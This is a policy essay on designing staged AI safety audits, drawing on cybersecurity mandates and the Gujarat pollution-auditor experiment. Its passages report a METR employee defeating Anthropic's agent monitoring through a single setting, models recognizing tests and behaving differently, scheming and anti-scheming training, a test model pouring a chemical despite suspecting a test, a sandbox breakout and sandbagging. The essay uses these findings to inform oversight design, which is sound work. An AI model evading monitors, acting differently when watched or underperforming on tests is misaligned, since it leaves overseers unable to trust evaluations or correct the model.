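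AI developers also know far more about their systems than regulators do. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, which made human review much less likely. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. FedRAMP's reviewers had a similar problem when they tried to understand GCC High from the documents Microsoft chose to provide.

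Qualified assessors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organizations specializing in safety evaluations of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time employees doing that work. Time is often a bigger constraint. Outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and sometimes they get only days. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days at OpenAI's offices. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

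AI developers, like cloud providers under FedRAMP, can have leverage over the organizations that assess them. A testing organization that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model, even if the developer doesn't pay for the testing. Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring an annual independent audit of large AI developers. But under the law, SB 315, the developer hires the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for FedRAMP.

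These similarities are strong enough that the main warning from the mandates applies to AI too. A good result deserves less confidence when the developer controls the evidence. But the similarities don't show that every safeguard will fail in the same way.

### Where AI is different

The Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, according to GAO. Each year 39,204 companies won contracts with the clause on controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is a fairer number to compare with the AI industry. The lesson about assessor capacity is weaker for AI because there are far fewer companies to assess; METR compared the safety policies of only twelve. Twenty full-time assessors at each of the twelve would be 240 people, which is perhaps most of those now in the field, but training that many is not impossible.

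But having so few developers strengthens the lesson about independence, because an assessor can't easily replace a client it upsets. Some developers may also be beyond assessors' reach, which is the best objection to optimism about capacity. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. National security rules could also keep foreign assessors out, so training more assessors wouldn't be enough.

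AI safeguards are less settled than cybersecurity controls. Security experts broadly agree that multifactor login and fast patching help, but AI assessors use different tests and often don't state what counts as passing. The lesson about scores therefore applies more strongly to AI, because a score based on a poor measure can mislead even if nobody games it. A plan is also easier to accept in place of a safeguard when a developer can truthfully say that nobody has invented the safeguard yet.

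The risk that a detailed checklist might lock in the wrong methods is a good reason to keep rules on alignment training flexible, but not to give developers more freedom over ordinary security. The Anthropic break-ins happened because of badly configured test environments, and Meta reportedly had a similar incident in August 2026. Isolating a dangerous test from the internet is a well-understood problem, and the cybersecurity lessons apply to it with little change.

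AI also changes faster. A CMMC certificate was supposed to last three years, while Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit could become misleading within days or weeks. The lesson that requirements become outdated therefore applies more strongly to AI. Even the thresholds for deciding which models to regulate can become outdated. California and New York base theirs on the computing power used in training, but developers can also improve a model's results by giving it more computing power when it answers a question. Two models with the same training could then differ considerably in what they can do.

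Speed can also help the assessors. AI can read logs and repeat tests far faster than people, and a developer may be able to fix a safeguard in days, whereas replacing a destroyer's network would take years. This speed is probably the best hope for keeping up. But the investigators at OpenAI had to rely on AI agents because they had too much material to read, and they then had to check for the agents' mistakes as well.

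The most troubling difference may be that an AI model can recognize a test and might change its behavior in response. A laptop behaves the same way whether or not an assessor is in the room. People behave differently when they are being assessed, and a company can prepare its staff for an inspection, but the assessor can still examine the laptops.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Transformer, an AI news site, reported that Apollo Research found so much awareness of testing in GPT-6 Astra that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. OpenAI cautioned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model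 is reliable in other settings.

Training could make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo on training models not to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue unapproved goals. The training reduced covert behavior but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognizing the test.

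It is uncertain how much a model's recognition that it is being tested affects the results. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling simulated robots. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the cases where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused that whole difference and arose in a fifth of the tests, the measured rate would be 36 percent instead of 39, a small error. If it arose in every test, the measured rate would be 24 percent, an error of 15 points.

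But suspicion may not have caused the difference. An obviously dangerous request could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, then poured the chemical anyway. Earlier experiments that artificially changed models' awareness of testing did change their behavior, but in different directions for different models.

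This difference strengthens the warning about scores and weakens the case for simulated attacks, at least when a test finds nothing wrong. The best objection is that bad results are still informative, because a model that breaks out of a hardened browser during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test.

The last difference is that some AI harms may be irreversible. Some cybersecurity harms are too, since the Defense Department can't get a stolen weapon design back, but the government could usually learn from a cybersecurity failure and tighten its rules before the next one. It might not have that chance if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic or escaped human control.

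Irreversible harm makes the consequences of gamed scores and scarce assessors worse, though it doesn't affect how likely either problem is. The case against accepting a plan in place of a safeguard is therefore stronger for the most dangerous abilities. A promise to install a missing control within 180 days may be tolerable from a parts maker with minor gaps, but it would be reckless to accept one for a model that can already help someone make a biological weapon.

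A skeptic could reply that known AI incidents have been recoverable, and that expensive rules for hypothetical catastrophes could cause the kind of backlash that stopped CMMC. That is a good reason to reserve the strictest rules for a few abilities. But because those rules are meant to prevent irreversible harm, the objection is a weak argument for waiting until a disaster to require the safeguards.

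## Designing staged AI safety requirements

A staged AI requirement could avoid many of the cybersecurity mandates' failures if developers didn't choose their assessors, pay them directly or know when someone would check the assessors' work. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where changes like these cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent and led the dirtiest factories to pollute less. AI models are harder to audit than smokestacks because assessors don't yet agree on what to measure. The evidence for the other design choices is weaker and comes mostly from mandates that went wrong.

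### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to get an environmental audit every year. A factory hires a certified private auditor, who measures its pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. An auditor can lose its certification for a false report and cannot audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards achieved little. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

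Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-inspection | None | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
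| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the re-inspections |

The researchers called the repeat visits back-checks. Half of them took place within ten days of the audit. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors.

Auditors reported that 7 percent of those factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors also reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit at 73 percent of the factories, while the back-checks found such readings at only 19 percent. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one that is low enough to pass but not so low that it looks suspicious.

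Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the usual system falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. The dirtiest factories accounted for almost all of the reduction. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The likely reason honest audits changed behavior mainly at the dirtiest factories is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme cases. It used them or threatened closure more than 70 percent of the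 time for readings over ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers tested them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue the changes depend on one another. An auditor can pocket a higher fee if nobody checks the work, and random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The results also cover only two years, and factories or auditors might eventually have found ways to corrupt the back-checkers. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory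 and benefits of $7,300.

### Choosing and paying AI assessors

An AI regulator could copy the first two changes by collecting a levy from large developers and assigning each developer an assessor from an approved list. The levy could be small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit of an AI company would cost $1 million or more. If twelve developers each had $500 million in annual revenue, a levy of 0.2 percent would raise $12 million, enough to audit each developer once at $1 million per audit.

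They also suggest that insurers could pay, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. That could work for ordinary business losses but would work poorly for the worst dangers. An insurer that caps its payout at $1 billion has little reason to pay for research into harms that would cost far more.

Random assignment is harder when few teams are qualified and each needs months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in similar situations, such as financial audits. A three-year term followed by a change of assessor would probably suit AI.

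The accuracy bonus is the part of the Gujarat experiment that doesn't transfer well to AI assessments. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and get close to the true value. Two AI assessors using the same weak test could agree and both be wrong, so a bonus for agreement would reward them for using the standard test instead of a better one. Regulators should leave the bonus out until the tests improve.

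### Checking without notice

Re-inspection can deter cheating even when most work goes unchecked. If each result has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, an assessor who falsifies ten results has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

It also matters that the developer not know when it is being tested. The Gujarat factories knew when their regular auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. An AI developer could similarly tighten its filters for the week of an assessment. To catch this, testers could open ordinary customer accounts and try to misuse the model without telling the company. They could split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, as real attackers have done.

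Inspections inside the company raise a fair security concern, since developers shouldn't give strangers access to their most valuable models at an hour's notice. The regulator could vet a small standing team in advance and give it badges and laptops, much as Anthropic has done for METR. The developer would also have to keep a copy of each model as the first assessors tested it. Otherwise, the developer could blame any difference in results on an update.

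### Attacks by government testers

Several governments already have institutes that test AI models. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in January 2026, and the American one had much less. Government testers don't need repeat business from a developer, and they may know things about foreign hackers that private assessors don't.

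The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when a government depends too much on a company's own experts. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96 percent of the plane's parts itself. In an internal survey, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management.

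But a government institute will struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and politicians could still influence it even if it is independent of the developer. A government that wants to win an AI race could cut the institute's budget or discourage unwelcome findings. A failed attack also proves little, especially if the model detected that it was being tested. A sensible rule would let a successful attack move a developer to a stricter stage but never let a failed one move it to a looser stage.

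### Penalties for false statements

A law could require a developer to sign specific statements, such as "no model has had open internet access during a hacking test since March 1", and fine it for knowingly or recklessly signing a false one. As with defense contractors, the regulator would depend heavily on insiders to learn that a statement was false. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a fine of 1 percent of revenue would be $100 million. A whistleblower who received 15 percent of that, the low end of the range under the False Claims Act, would get $15 million, enough to make many engineers consider risking their careers.

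Developers might respond by saying as little as possible, but the regulator can reduce this risk by writing the statements itself. The MORSECORP case suggests that developers would also need a grace period for corrections, so that they don't avoid outside reviews.

Assessors also need some legal protection, because they have far less money than the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues worry that fear of lawsuits could make assessors turn down the riskiest systems, so they favor protecting those who work in good faith and follow accepted practices. They are rightly more cautious about shielding developers, because a company that gets broad immunity in return for a shallow audit has less reason to be careful.

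### Starting a stage when assessors are available

CMMC was not the only security program with too few people to check compliance. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven American security programs, reports that the office enforcing health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and data breaches rose. At one point the office had 60 investigators.

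An AI regulator could estimate how many weeks of assessors' time a new stage needs, publish the estimate alongside the number of weeks available, and start with the most dangerous developers if there aren't enough assessors for everyone. This is better than making each developer find its own assessor. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI requires independent evaluation at least to the extent that a company can find a qualified evaluator, which gives companies an incentive not to search thoroughly.

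A rule that delays checks until there are enough assessors could prolong the shortage and delay the checks indefinitely, because assessors won't train for work that may never arrive. The law should therefore set a final date after which government staff do the checks, even if those checks are shallower. Other safety requirements should not be delayed, since a developer can, for example, isolate a dangerous test from the internet without an assessor's permission.

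### Revising requirements on a schedule

The federal program for securing chemical plants went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and some plants found that the standards no longer applied to them. The program's legal authority then expired in 2023, and CISA could no longer enforce it. The outdated guidance is a reason to schedule revisions of AI safety requirements. To avoid a similar lapse in enforcement, an old requirement should stay in force until a new one replaces it, even if lawmakers miss the deadline.

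The parts of a requirement can also change at different speeds. Lawmakers could set a lasting goal, such as preventing the theft of a dangerous model, and let the regulator replace the tests every year. An assessment should expire sooner if the developer makes a major change to the model or its safeguards.

Companies can lobby for an easier test each time one is revised. Running the old and new tests side by side for a year would help. If a developer's model failed 12 of 50 tasks under the old test and 2 of 50 under the new one, people could ask whether the model had improved or the test had become easier.

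### Publishing what was counted

The Gujarat researchers could spot the suspicious cluster of readings because the audit reports contained measurements. If the auditors had reported only "pass" or "fail", the regulator would have seen 93 percent of the factories passing the particulate test and would have had less reason to doubt the results.

An AI assessment should be equally specific. For example, a report could say that assessors tested three of a developer's 14 models, attacked 40 of the 60 safeguards, and read documents about the other 20. Brundage and colleagues want public summaries to include the audit's scope and level of confidence, and they want the auditor to confirm that a company's summary is fair.

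Developers can reasonably object to publishing anything that would help attackers, such as the wording of a successful jailbreak. But disclosing the number of models tested seems unlikely to help anyone steal a model.

### Assurance levels and safety cases

Different kinds of audit justify different amounts of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The table simplifies their descriptions and includes their rough cost estimates and their predictions, made in January 2026, of when each level would be possible.

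| Level | Length and cost | What it could catch | What it could miss | Possible when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy work and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
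| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

The paper's dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. It recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second, in the near term, for the leading companies. Some of its authors work for organizations that could be paid to do the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, but the paper lists what each level misses more frankly than a sales pitch usually would.

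At the second level and above, assessors would examine the developer's safety case, which is the developer's argument that a system is safe enough. For example, a developer might argue that its model won't help a novice make a biological weapon because the model refuses such requests, a filter catches most of the answers that get through, and staff quickly ban anyone who keeps trying. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as test results for the filter.

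A safety case has an advantage over a score like the one defense contractors use, because a single bad step can ruin the whole argument, while a contractor that loses one point out of 110 still looks excellent. For example, if the staff who ban abusive users work only on weekdays, an attacker can start on Friday night and continue through the weekend. However, the developer writes the argument and can leave out awkward facts, so assessors have to look for missing steps as well as check the stated ones.

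The main alternative to a safety case is a catalog of controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), for instance, gives auditors procedures for evaluating these controls at companies that build AI models. Catalogs suit logins and backups, where experts know what works. Safety cases make more sense for a new model's behavior.

### Proposals based on FedRAMP and CMMC

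In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024) drew lessons for AI directly from the cybersecurity mandates. He recommended requiring audits only for riskier AI systems, partly because of CMMC's expected cost. A self-assessment would cost a contractor about $14,300 a year, and outside certification about $37,000. Certifying almost all of the roughly 80,000 companies with sensitive information would add about $1.8 billion a year. He also wanted the government to keep final approval.

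He thought outside auditors could work well for AI because, as in FedRAMP, they would assess a single product rather than a whole company. This argument was more persuasive before FedRAMP approved GCC High at the end of 2024. Assessing a single product also misses dangers that arise before the product exists, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues are right to want audits of the whole company, including the models only its staff use.

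The RAND study compared four approaches: mandatory government standards, a version of FedRAMP for AI companies, an industry certificate, and voluntary cooperation. It rated mandatory standards highest for security and likelihood of compliance, but also rated them the most burdensome. The FedRAMP version got a middle rating on all three, largely because it would cover only companies that want to sell to the government. These ratings are informed guesses, because Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on the existing programs to say which produced the best security.

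Federal AI rules were still being debated in mid-2026. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for them on June 2, a day after a White House order on AI security and alongside a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act.

### A three-stage requirement, worked through

This example shows how these elements might work together for hacking, one of several dangers a full law would cover. Tamarack is an imaginary developer with $4 billion in annual revenue. The numbers are invented, but at $10,000 per assessor-week (one assessor working for one week), the costs would be close to the estimates for the first three assurance levels.

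| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over $500 million in revenue and one of the year's most capable models | A model can break into well-protected systems with an expert's help, or testers can't rule it out | A model can do this alone, or testers can't rule it out |
| New safeguards | Isolated hacking tests; a list of all models | Monitoring of all internal use; no employee can copy the model alone | Isolation during training as well |
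| Evidence | Signed statements and tests of one system | A full safety case; repeats of some company tests; a government attack | Continuous access, computing records and regular government attacks |
| Assessor-weeks a year | 30 | 100 | 400 |
| Time to fix gaps | 90 days, for minor ones | 30 days, for minor ones | None |

In a normal year, Tamarack is at Stage 1, and five assessors spend six weeks there. On May 4, an unreleased model helps a Tamarack engineer break out of a hardened browser through an unknown flaw. Stage 2 begins that day. Tamarack must put the new safeguards in place before it does any more work with the model, apart from fixing minor gaps. The assessors have 90 days, until August 2, to finish their review.

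The consequences of missing that date depend on who caused the delay, though the safeguards stay in place either way. If Tamarack took five weeks to hand over its logs, it can't release the model or train a more capable one until the review is finished. If the assessors were short of staff, the government institute picks five claims from the safety case and tests them within 30 days. Tamarack can continue if all five pass, but the assessors must still finish the full review.

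Assessing twelve developers, with six at Stage 1, four at Stage 2 and two at Stage 3, would take 1,380 assessor-weeks a year, or about 31 people working 44 weeks each. If all twelve reached Stage 3, it would take about 109 people. Back-checks might add a fifth. This seems achievable for a field that already has a few hundred specialists, although many work on other dangers and some would have conflicts of interest.

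### How Tamarack might cheat

The easiest way to avoid Stage 2 would be to test the model badly. Suppose the regulator sets the Stage 2 trigger at success on 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Tamarack gives its model one short try at each task, and the model scores 18 percent. The government institute then gives the same model ten tries and better tools, and the model scores 34 percent. Tamarack moves to Stage 2 and has to explain its testing.

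The regulator should also compare results across companies. If five of six developers reported scores between 15 and 20 percent, all five would be just under the limit, like the factories in Gujarat. That would be a good reason to back-check them all, though it wouldn't prove that anyone cheated.

| What Tamarack might try | What could catch it | What might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on the test questions | Secret tests, and hidden markers in the questions that later reveal whether the model has seen them | Training on very similar questions |
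| Leave a dangerous model off its list | Computing records and whistleblowers | A small training run hidden among many others |
| Move the model to a subsidiary with little revenue | A rule that counts the whole corporate group | A deal with a company that looks independent |
| Loosen the filters after the review | Testers with ordinary customer accounts | Changes that affect only a few customers |
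| Write a vague safety case | Required claims, with missing evidence counted against the company | Precise claims about unimportant things |
| Delay the assessors and blame them | A dated record of every request and answer | Disputes about whether a request was reasonable |

Hidden models are the hardest problem on this list. Tracking all of a company's computing power is technically difficult, and assessors at Stage 2 would probably miss a secret training run unless an employee reported it. The rule also can't deal fully with a model that deliberately does badly on a test, though the "can't rule it out" part of the trigger helps because assessors who suspect this don't have to prove it.

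### Critics of staged rules

Some people would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them work out how to prevent it. This avoids arguments about checklists, and a company that knows its own systems may find cheaper safeguards than a regulator would. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford. If a developer worth $50 billion caused a $1 trillion disaster, it could pay at most 5 percent of the damage, so it would have too little reason to prevent the rest. Victims would also have to prove that the model was responsible. Insurance could cover some of the damage that a developer couldn't pay for, but some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI.

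Others prefer licensing, which requires an operator to get permission before it starts, as with nuclear power plants. A licensing requirement would have kept agencies from depending on GCC High before FedRAMP finished reviewing it. Licensing is a good model for Stage 3, but the licensing agency still needs trustworthy evidence. The 737 MAX crashed even though the government had approved it.

Early rules could also lock in weak science. The computing-power thresholds in California's and New York's laws are already becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. A law that names today's tests could keep assessors running them for years after they become useless. But if the law leaves the choice of test entirely open, a developer can shop for an assessor with an easier one. The safest requirements to write into law are those that would remain useful after almost any change in the science, such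 as keeping logs, preserving copies of tested models and giving assessors access.

Some defenders of process rules think even a flawed requirement is better than none. Brundage and colleagues take this view of their lowest assurance level, which they say provides "meaningful evidence compared to self-assessment alone". That is plausible if an independent assessor does the tests and someone is prepared to act on the results. The old system in Gujarat met neither condition. Factories paid for thousands of readings, but the regulator trusted the readings so little that it reviewed the reports mostly as a formality.
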